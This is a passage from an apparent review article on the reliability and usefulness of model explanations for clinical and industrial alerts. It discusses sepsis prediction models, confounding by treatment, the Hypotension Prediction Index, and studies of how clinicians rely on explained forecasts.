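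Brankovic and colleagues conclude that explanations shouldn't guide treatment unless different methods agree and changing the inputs changes both the forecast and the real outcome. They still think an explanation that is right half the time could help a clinician who knows little about the patient. They discussed the results with only one clinical specialist and planned a further study with clinicians.

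### Why the next alarm isn't the cause

A red flag records the first measurement to cross a limit, and that measurement is usually a symptom. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally. The heart speeds up to compensate, and blood pressure falls later. At 11:00, the model forecasts a red flag and the explanation ranks heart rate first. At 15:00, blood pressure crosses its limit before heart rate does. The explanation counts as wrong in the test, although the fast heart rate was an early sign of the bleeding. If the hospital had set a lower limit for heart rate, the same explanation would have counted as right.

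An explanation can also match the red flag without identifying the illness. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 91% and the limit is 90%, a model needs only the latest reading to forecast the alarm. The explanation will rank oxygen first, and the red flag will probably be for oxygen. The doctor can't tell from either whether the patient has pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or fluid around it, and these need different treatments.

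The test also leaves out false alerts, because no red flag follows them. In those cases, a misleading explanation could lead to unnecessary treatment. So the benchmark measures whether an explanation predicts the next abnormal vital sign, which is useful for deciding what to watch, but not whether it identifies the illness.

### Features that record care

Like length of stay, the number of recorded vital signs in the Brisbane data described the patient's care rather than their body. Deep Taylor decomposition ranked it first across all patients, ahead of length of stay and oxygen saturation. The model can pick up the staff's judgment from this number, as in the earlier example of worried nurses.

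Such features are informative because sick patients have more data recorded. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had about 5 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and about 7 times as many days with drug orders.

The hour at which staff order a test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Hospitals usually take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, so a sample taken at 3 a.m. often means that someone was concerned. The same review describes how researchers attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that part of the rhythm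 came from sampling sicker patients more often. A clinician could make the same mistake when an explanation highlights glucose readings from a particular time of night.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how far a model can get on such information alone. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals, using patient details and the list of items charged on the first day, such as scans, blood tests and drugs. The networks received no vital signs and no test results. The table compares their AUROCs with published results for models that used full medical records:

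| Outcome | Charges and patient details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full-record models came from only two hospitals and had the first 24 hours of data, while the charges model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can predict death fairly well from what doctors do, without any measurement of the patient's condition. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide doctors should beat these scores before anyone credits it with new insight. A forecast that reflects doctors' decisions can still be useful for other purposes, such as planning beds.

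Developers can test how much a model relies on the pattern of tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports control analyses that measured how much of its model's performance came from this pattern.

### A sepsis model that followed doctors' suspicions

The best-documented case is the Epic sepsis model. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. According to NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart, lung and blood research, Epic had also defined sepsis by the treatment and care patients received.

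Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They recorded when each patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They also recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, as signs that someone suspected it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then took the highest score from each stay, using only scores from before a given moment:

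| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before treatment or testing to a coin toss, which would have an AUROC of 0.5.

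Some of the drop would occur even without losing the doctors' orders, because earlier in a stay any model has less data and the event is further away. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, patient details and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded model scores from after the first order, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would therefore have happened anyway, and its reliance on orders could explain the remaining 0.06.

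Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. The new model clearly does more than repeat clinicians' orders. For predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

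The model may still pick up earlier signs of clinicians' concern. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments among its inputs, and a nurse can record a worry hours before a doctor orders a culture. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

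A model's accuracy over a whole stay can also make a single alert seem more reliable than it is. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A bedside explanation describes one score at one moment, so the lower figure is more relevant to its reader.

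### What an explanation reveals and hides

If a model relies on an antibiotic order, a faithful attribution will give that order a high score, and the doctor who placed it can see that the alert adds little. Before buying a model, a hospital could also use such attributions to check how often orders rank above vital signs. The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, so anyone with its coefficients wouldn't have needed a post-hoc method. Its problem was what it had learned, and readable coefficients don't prevent a model from learning the same thing.

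The doctor's suspicion is harder to recognize when the explanation labels it as a measurement. Suppose a model forecasts a sepsis risk of 3% for patients without a lactate test, 8% for those with a normal result and 20% for those with a high one. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders the test, which comes back normal. The patient's forecast is still 5 percentage points higher than an untested patient's, so the explanation lists "lactate" as a reason for concern despite the normal result.

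The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign. If a quarter of tested patients have a high result, the average forecast for all tested patients is 11%, and the normal result lowers the forecast risk by 3 points relative to that average. An explanation that shows "test ordered" separately from the result would prevent some of this confusion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a similar case in which a normal result leads the doctor to rule out a disease, but the model still forecasts high risk because the test was ordered. They warn that the doctor may then change the patient's care to find out what the model has detected.

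Removing orders from the inputs doesn't solve the whole problem, because they may also be part of the outcome. In the Danish system, every input was a measurement. But Lauritsen and colleagues lacked the oxygen measurements needed to diagnose acute lung injury, so they counted the first use of a breathing-support mask or similar ventilation as its onset. The model therefore forecasts when staff will start a treatment, and an explanation that highlights fast breathing may reflect what prompts doctors to start it.

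Most sepsis models have a milder version of this problem. The usual research definition requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which researchers identify from a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out patients with untreated sepsis. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) also uses suspected infection to define its outcome. An attribution would not show a clinician how the developers defined the outcome.

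### A helpful drug with a harmful score

Treatments cause a further problem when they are inputs, because doctors choose who receives them. Consider 1,000 invented patients and a drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter. Doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with the drug | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Severe, without it | 50 | 20 | 40% |
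| Mild, with the drug | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Mild, without it | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| **Everyone with the drug** | **250** | **48** | **19.2%** |
| **Everyone without it** | **750** | **48** | **6.4%** |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who receive it die three times as often. A model whose inputs include the drug but not the severity will forecast a 19.2% risk of death for treated patients, compared with an average of 9.6%. A faithful attribution then assigns 9.6 percentage points of that risk to the drug. This correctly describes the model, but a doctor who took it as advice would withhold a drug that saves lives.

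Giving the model the severity as well doesn't always correct the score. Suppose it now forecasts the right death rate for all four groups, and a doctor asks about a severely ill patient who received the drug. As with the two thermometers, the SHAP value depends on how the software fills in the missing input:

| Known input | Forecast if the missing input is filled in independently | Forecast if the missing input is filled in from the other |
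|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Drug only | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| Severity only | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Score for the drug** | **−4.35 points** | **+3.55 points** |

The drug's score is negative, meaning it lowers the risk, when the software fills in severity independently of the drug. The score becomes positive when the software infers severity from the drug, because receiving the drug suggests that the patient is severely ill. Real models fall between these examples because vital signs capture only part of what a doctor notices about severity.

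A useless treatment can look protective for the same reason. If physiotherapists take only stable patients for a walk, patients who walk will rarely deteriorate, even if walking does nothing for them.

In the intensive-care study, total exposure to neuromuscular blockers, drugs that temporarily paralyze the muscles, was among the strongest predictors of a weak diaphragm. The drugs may weaken the muscle, but doctors also tend to give them to patients with the worst lung failure, who are likely to do badly anyway. SHAP values can't distinguish between these explanations. Wang, Bai and Jin nevertheless used their SHAP charts partly to look for risk factors that staff could change, and a doctor who cut the dose on that basis might harm a patient who needed it.

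*Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* (2026) more cautiously treats such inputs as signs of how ill the patient is, not as causes of the outcome. Finding out whether less of a drug would help requires a randomized trial, or an analysis that compares treated and untreated patients who were equally ill beforehand.

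## What engineers and clinicians can act on

An explanation is actionable if it helps its user decide what to check, repair or treat next. How much information it must provide depends on the decision. If an explanation attributes a pump alarm to temperature, an engineer can compare the thermometer with a second one in minutes, and loses little if the explanation was wrong. Stopping the pump for a repair requires much more information.

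### From checking to treating

| Decision | What the user needs to know | Can an attribution supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sensor or repeat the measurement | Which channel raised the forecast | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Inspect a part or examine the patient | Where the fault or illness might be | Partly, because the abnormal channel may be far from the fault |
| Repair, stop the machine or treat | What is wrong, what the action would change, and how soon it has to happen | No |

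Decisions about repair and treatment require the most from an explanation because the engineer or clinician has to predict the effect of an action. An attribution describes how the model used past readings, so it doesn't show what new grease would do for a bearing or what a drug would do for a patient.

Mistakes also cause greater losses at this stage. Suppose a plant's model is right as often as the Qatari one, in 27 of 45 warnings, but gives several days' notice. A breakdown stops production for 20 hours, a repair in advance stops it for 15, and an inspection that always finds the fault stops it for 1. Repairing a pump after every warning would prevent 540 hours of stopped production but cause 675. Inspecting first and repairing only the 27 faulty pumps would prevent the same 540 hours and cause 450.

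In general, acting on a warning pays off if

$$p>\frac{c}{b}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is needed, $c$ is its cost and $b$ is the loss it prevents. A repair without an inspection pays off only above 15/20, or 75%, and these warnings are right 60% of the time. If the explanation also names the wrong part in half of the correct warnings, replacing the named part would be the right repair only 30% of the time. The same explanation could still be useful for choosing where to start the inspection.

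### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care and emergency departments of a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined receiving an alarm that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest, which they hadn't suspected. From the answers, the researchers derived three criteria for a useful explanation:

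- It should suit the task, leaving out what clinicians already know or can't use. Age isn't worth highlighting if the next steps are the same at every age.
- It should inform the next step, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or choosing a treatment. The researchers consider an explanation less important if it improves understanding of the model but doesn't affect the work.
- It should be consistent, changing when the prediction changes but not because of differences in how developers built the model.

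These criteria can conflict with faithfulness. If a patient's forecast is 30 points above average and age accounts for 20 of those points, a screen that omits age will make the vital signs look like the whole reason for the alert. Consistency can also conflict with faithfulness, because faithful explanations of models that rely on different vital signs will differ.

The clinicians wanted to know which variables drove a prediction and, in intensive care, what change in the patient's state had led to it. When there was very little time to act, they saw no use for counterfactual explanations or examples of similar patients. This is a problem for counterfactual methods because advice about what to change seems most valuable in an emergency. But the clinicians were responding to hypothetical alarms, and most already knew a fair amount about machine learning, so other clinicians might want something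 different.

More recent interviews support the emphasis on the next step. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The participants valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it against everything else they knew. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine facts. A senior nurse pointed out that staff already know that longer stays bring more complications, so "length of stay", a frequent top explanation in the Brisbane benchmark, adds nothing.

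Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once its users have learned to trust it. This is plausible, but each participant was interviewed only once and none had used an AI decision-support tool. The interviews therefore record what clinicians expect, and following the same staff for a year could produce different findings.

### Is it safe to ignore conflicting explanations?

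Rahman and colleagues showed the participants two real cases from a model that forecasts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with two lists of three factors, one from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor on the first list matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while no factor on the second list did. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

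The conflicts didn't worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job anyway.

This attitude is reasonable if the next step is to examine the patient. Suppose one list puts oxygen saturation first and the other puts blood pressure first. A nurse who measures both at the bedside will get the same readings whichever list is shown. But suppose a doctor orders fluids by telephone because the list mentions low blood pressure. If the patient has a failing heart and fluid in the lungs, the treatment could make breathing harder. The other list might have prompted the doctor to ask about the lungs first.

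A clinician also can't know in advance that an alert is accurate. The researchers chose two correct alerts to find out whether poor explanations would lead staff to dismiss good predictions. On a real ward, many alerts are false. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of the model's warnings were correct.

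Conflicting explanations might help staff identify false alerts. Suppose 40% of alerts are correct, and two methods give conflicting explanations for 30% of the correct alerts and 60% of the false ones. Out of 100 alerts, 12 correct ones and 36 false ones would have conflicting explanations, so an alert with conflicting explanations would have only a 25% chance of being correct. If conflicts were equally common among correct and false alerts, the chance would stay at 40% and staff could safely ignore the conflict. A hospital could check whether conflicts are more common among false alerts by running both methods on its past alerts. The interviews don't answer this question, and Rahman and colleagues recommend further research on predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

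### Many explanations, few decisions

Researchers now explain most models for sepsis patients but seldom connect the explanations to decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri et al., 2026) reviews 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes. Sixty-four included explanations, most often SHAP values. The explanations were usually a single feature ranking for the whole dataset, and few studies linked them to a risk threshold, a treatment or a change in what clinicians did. Only three studies evaluated a model prospectively.

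The highest-ranked inputs typically included age, lactate and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor can't change a patient's age, and the other two may only reflect how ill the patient is. Mazza and colleagues argue that a useful model should help clinicians make practical decisions, such as whether to monitor a patient more closely, call a senior doctor or change the support for a failing organ.

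About half of the studies assessed clinical utility, often with decision-curve analysis. This analysis weighs correct alerts against false ones at different risk thresholds, much like the calculation for the pumps. Because it evaluates only the forecast, adding a SHAP chart does not change the decision curve, and a good curve is not evidence that the chart helps.

Surveys of staff show how often an alert changes anything. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, studied a sepsis alert on the ordinary wards of a Philadelphia hospital in late 2016. They surveyed nurses and providers, meaning doctors and other staff who prescribe treatment, within six hours of each alert:

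| Response | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Identified new clinical findings after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Didn't change their view of the patient's sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

There were 362 alerts, but only 180 nurses and 107 providers responded, so the 30% is about 54 nurses and the 9% about 10 providers. Those who didn't respond may have found the alerts even less useful, or may have been busy. The survey also didn't compare alerts with and without explanations. Most respondents already had a view of the patient's risk and kept it, which suggests one limit on what an explanation can add.

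An alert can be correct and still come too late to affect a decision. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 80 doctors in training, of whom 18 found their hospital's sepsis alert helpful. Among the 67 who were dissatisfied with the alert or an accompanying advice tool, 75% said the tools often flagged patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, and 69% said the alert was redundant because patients with sepsis already had the right orders. A better explanation might help a doctor dismiss a false alert faster, but it can't make an alert useful if the right orders are already in place.

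Staff have been more positive about messages that name a missing step. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department that sent doctors reminders about blood cultures, antibiotics and lactate tests. Doctors rated the messages helpful in 87% of 70 survey responses. One said a message had alerted them that nobody had ordered cultures. The department sent 371 messages, so the responses cover at most a fifth of them, and satisfied doctors may have been more likely to reply. Still, doctors could act on these messages without being told how a model had reached its output.

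A prompt response to an alert may matter more than the explanation that comes with it. Azamfirei and colleagues also describe results from TREWS, a sepsis warning system used in five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when they confirmed an alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. But response times were not randomized, so clinicians may have responded faster when sepsis was obvious or the ward was quiet, and either could have affected survival.

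### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Anesthetists already use the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial model whose forecasts come with guidance on treatment. It warns of low blood pressure, usually during surgery. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, it uses 23 features of the arterial pressure waveform, the curve of pressure in an artery during each heartbeat. It outputs a number from 0 to 100. When the number is high, mean arterial pressure is likely to fall below 65 mmHg within minutes.

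The number alone doesn't show which treatment to give. Mean arterial pressure is roughly the amount of blood that the heart pumps per minute multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels:

$$\text{pressure}\approx\text{flow}\times\text{resistance}$$

Pressure can therefore fall because too little blood returns to the heart, because the heart beats too weakly, or because the vessels have widened. These need different treatments, so hospitals combine the index with other measurements. *Year in Review 2025* describes the protocol that Habicher and colleagues used in a trial with 150 lung surgery patients:

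1. Start when the index reaches 70.
2. Check how much the volume of blood pumped per beat varies. If it varies by 12% or more, give fluid, and continue only if the volume per beat rises by at least 10%.
3. If the patient doesn't respond to fluid or remains unstable, and the heart is pumping too little, give dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat.
4. If the heart is pumping enough but mean pressure is still 65 mmHg or lower, give a drug that narrows the blood vessels.

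The protocol's extra measurements describe the patient but don't explain the model, since the anesthetist never learns which of the 23 features raised the index. In the second step, the anesthetist also tests the treatment by giving some fluid and watching the response, which provides evidence of cause and effect that an attribution can't.

Trials have mostly found that patients spend less time with low blood pressure when their treatment follows the hypotension prediction index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* combined 11 randomized trials with 789 patients in total. Patients treated using the index each had about 16 fewer minutes of low pressure and 3.4 fewer episodes.

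The benefit to patients' health is less certain. In the lung surgery trial, 5 of 75 patients in the index group had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group, too few to show a difference. *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on a larger 2025 trial in abdominal surgery, refers to the "elusive promise of renal protection". *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial of 96 patients having caesarean sections, found less nausea and vomiting with the index, a benefit patients would notice. But *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, found more high blood pressure in the index group and greater use of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, so some of those patients may have received treatment they didn't need.

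The main criticism is that the index mostly repeats the patient's present blood pressure. According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, the developers used outcome information to select the training data. Suppose a dataset includes pressures of 70 mmHg only from patients whose pressure soon fell below 65. A model trained on it would learn that a pressure of 70 is always followed by a fall below 65, and it would look very accurate on test data selected in the same way.

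In a study of 100 surgery patients, the rank correlation between the Hypotension Prediction Index and current blood pressure was 0.99 in absolute value, so sorting moments by the index would put them in almost the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest pressure. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* reports that the index's usual alarm level of 85 corresponds to a pressure of 72–76 mmHg, and suggests that an ordinary pressure alarm set in this range might work as well. A faithful explanation of the index would therefore give the anesthetist little information beyond the pressure reading already on the monitor.

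The index can also leave little time to act. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* tested it on intensive care patients during dialysis. The median patient had 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. When an alarm was correct, low pressure followed after an average of 103 seconds, and the average pressure at that moment was already 63.4 mmHg. These patients differ from those in the surgical trials, so the index may give more warning in an operating room.

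The criticism doesn't invalidate the trial results, but it leaves their cause unclear. Most trials compared the index plus a treatment protocol with usual care, so the protocol alone may have produced the improvement. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a more informative design, with separate groups for usual care, the protocol alone, and the protocol with the index. That trial was a pilot with only 25 patients planned per group. An even more direct test would give every patient the same protocol, starting either when the index reaches 85 or when pressure falls to about 73 mmHg.

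### What operators and maintenance crews need

Fung and colleagues point out that the inputs of an industrial anomaly detector correspond directly to physical components, so operators can use an attribution as a list of places to check. A clinician who sees "heart rate" in an attribution still has to work out which organ is responsible. Operators lose this advantage when the faulty part has no sensor, as with the leaking tank whose inlet valve looked abnormal.

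In *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed engineers, vendors and consultants who work with industrial alarms. They identified three stages of work: setting up the detection system, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and improving the alarm system afterwards. The obstacles to adopting machine learning were limited technical capability, regulatory requirements and low trust in the technology.

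Most research on explanations concerns the diagnosis stage, but explanations may be better suited to the later stage. Suppose temperature is the top channel in 30 false alarms, all on hot afternoons. An engineer who reviews the alarms together can adjust the model for the weather. This requires only a faithful attribution, not a fault diagnosis, and slow methods are practical because the review is not urgent. However, the interviews recorded only opinions, as did the earlier survey, in which operators thought a ranked list of channels would be moderately useful. Neither shows whether operators with a list find faults faster or manage alarms better.

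False alerts are a current concern in aircraft maintenance. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. False alerts are expensive if crews remove a working part in response, and crews who find too many healthy parts may start to ignore the alerts.

False alerts are hard to count because when a mechanic replaces a pump before it fails, nobody sees whether it would have failed. Inspecting the old pump in a workshop can reveal wear, but not always how many more flights it would have lasted. Boeing notes that the industry has no standards for the full life cycle of a predictive alert, and that the parties may want to optimize different things. For example, an airline that wants to avoid delays might accept a false alert that a parts supplier would count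 as a failure of the system.

Some alerts need almost no explanation. Boeing lists tire pressure, brake wear and fuel filter checks among the first maintenance tasks approved for this approach on its 787. Each task concerns one part, so a crew that receives an alert knows what to check. Explanations are more useful when an alert covers a whole engine and a dozen parts could be responsible.

Maintenance crews also need to know how long a repair can wait. In interviews published by the NBAA, an American trade association for business aviation, one maintenance specialist described scheduling repairs for a planned stop or overnight, so that "the airplane comes to us on purpose". Planners can't choose that date from an attribution, because even if vibration accounts for most of an alert, the part might last 4 more flights or 40. They need the forecast of remaining useful life, with its uncertainty.

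### Explanations written by language models

Developers can also give sensor readings and attribution scores to a language model and ask it to write an explanation. In the earlier pump example, the scores were 35 points for vibration and 25 for temperature. A language model might turn these into "The bearing is overheating because it needs grease. Regrease it within 24 hours." This is far easier to act on than two numbers, but the language model added the bearing, the grease and the deadline, none of which were in the scores.

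These additions may be correct, especially if the model has the pump's manual and repair history. But a test of whether the scores are faithful doesn't cover them, so they need their own checks. Suppose engineers review 100 explanations and find that 95 report the scores correctly, while 60 name the fault the mechanic later found. Describing the explanations as 95% accurate would mislead a crew that wants to know which part to replace. Finding out whether the text leads to better repairs than the scores alone would require comparing repairs made with each.

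The Australian interviews suggest that such text could appeal to some clinicians but could fail if it is long or complicated. Three of the 14 participants wanted a detailed analysis of why the patient might be deteriorating, such as a warning that put possible sepsis first, which a list of vital signs doesn't provide. But five wanted clear graphics with as little text as possible, and seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A language model could meet both requests with one short line that names a possible cause and a test to confirm it, placed next to the readings and clearly labelled as a suggestion.

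## Do explanations help people reject wrong forecasts?

An explanation is supposed to help an engineer or clinician decide whether to believe a warning, because someone who sees the reason for a forecast may notice when the reason is bad. Suppose a pump alarm is based mainly on readings from a temperature sensor whose cable has come loose. An engineer who knows about the cable and sees "temperature" at the top of the explanation can dismiss the alarm.

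This argument has five premises:

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. A wrong forecast produces a visibly odd explanation.
3. The user looks at the explanation.
4. The user recognizes that it is odd.
5. The user corrects the decision.

Users correct a wrong forecast only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 80% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, users would correct about a third of wrong forecasts, since $0.8^5\approx0.33$.

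### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision moves towards the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Researchers often ask for a decision before and after the person sees the output, and calculate

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, the model predicts 60%, and the doctor settles on 32%, the weight is 12/40, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the model and 1 if the doctor adopts its figure.

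A useful explanation should raise the weight people give a forecast when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. An average can hide both effects. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are right and doctors give every forecast a weight of 0.35. With explanations, they give the right forecasts 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average is still 0.35, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

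### A favorable result from the operating room

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe Prescience, a system that forecasts low blood oxygen during general anesthesia. They built it with data from more than 50,000 surgeries. Its display shows how the patient's risk compares with normal and which factors raise or lower it, such as shallow breaths or a high body mass index.

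Five anesthesiologists judged recorded surgeries. In one task, they estimated the risk of low oxygen at any time during the operation, and in the other, the risk within the next five minutes. Each saw Prescience's output for about half of the cases and never judged the same case twice. The table shows their AUROCs:

| | Whole operation | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
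| Anesthesiologists with the forecast and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but nobody saw the forecast without the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the forecast or the explanation helped. An anesthesiologist who ignored the explanation and copied the forecast would have done better than the group did. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when the anesthesiologists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them spot the model's errors, those changes should have improved on the model's estimate.

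The results may also differ in a real operating room, because low oxygen followed about a third of the moments in the five-minute task, far more than in ordinary surgery. Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) wrote in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that prediction models for anesthesia were still largely unused at the bedside.

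Researchers have to compare forecasts shown with an explanation to the same forecasts shown alone to isolate the explanation's effect. They also have to include forecasts they know are wrong to find out whether the explanation helps people reject errors.

### When the explanation is made up

People can fail to notice that an explanation doesn't show what the model used. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 doctors in Vienna to estimate, under time pressure, the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients. The doctors believed they were getting advice from two AI systems, one of which explained its output. Both systems actually showed the same figure, from a scoring formula for Covid patients, and the explanation was a chart of real and fictional factors with randomly generated values.

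The doctors gave the advice a median weight of 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Months later, those who remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with the chart at 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other. So the meaningless chart apparently increased trust without changing decisions. However, months-old memories are weak evidence, and some doctors had questioned parts of the explanation.

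The study did not measure whether the final estimates were right, and it couldn't test whether a faithful explanation would have helped. But it does show that asking users whether they trust an explained system is a poor way to find out whether the explanation is real.

### Wrong forecasts with sensible explanations

Even a faithful explanation of a wrong forecast can look normal. Suppose ten ward patients have the same fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and a model gives each a 30% risk of deterioration. Three of them deteriorate. All ten get the same explanation, like the machine faults with identical readings described earlier, so a nurse can't use it to tell which three patients to worry about.

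An explanation can therefore expose an error only when the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as the loose temperature sensor. Even then, the chart would look the same if the pump really were overheating, so the engineer has to know about the cable to recognize the mistake.

Explanations written by language models can make errors look more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless but irregular mole that an image model mistook for melanoma. A language model, GPT-4V, then explained the wrong diagnosis by citing the mole's uneven shape, a standard warning sign. According to Xu and colleagues, such explanations rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

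A good forecast can also come with an odd explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that several intensive-care doctors found the variables in an explanation physiologically implausible. But machine learning is useful partly because it can find patterns doctors don't normally see, and those patterns may look implausible too. Doctors who rejected every forecast with a strange explanation would lose some of the forecasts that add the most to their own judgment.

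### Where doctors look

Researchers at Imperial College London tracked doctors' eye movements in a simulated intensive care unit. Each doctor examined a mannequin that represented six patients with sepsis in turn. For each patient, the doctor prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription.

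The researchers had invented the six recommendations, making four safe and two dangerously high or low. The explanations included a list of the most important inputs, the predicted effect on mortality, a comparison with other doses, and similar cases from the training data.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable eye-tracking data from 19 doctors. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which wasn't a clear difference.

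The sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. A more serious limit is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them for longer would not have revealed the error. The experiment therefore shows where doctors looked, but not whether a more informative explanation would have helped.

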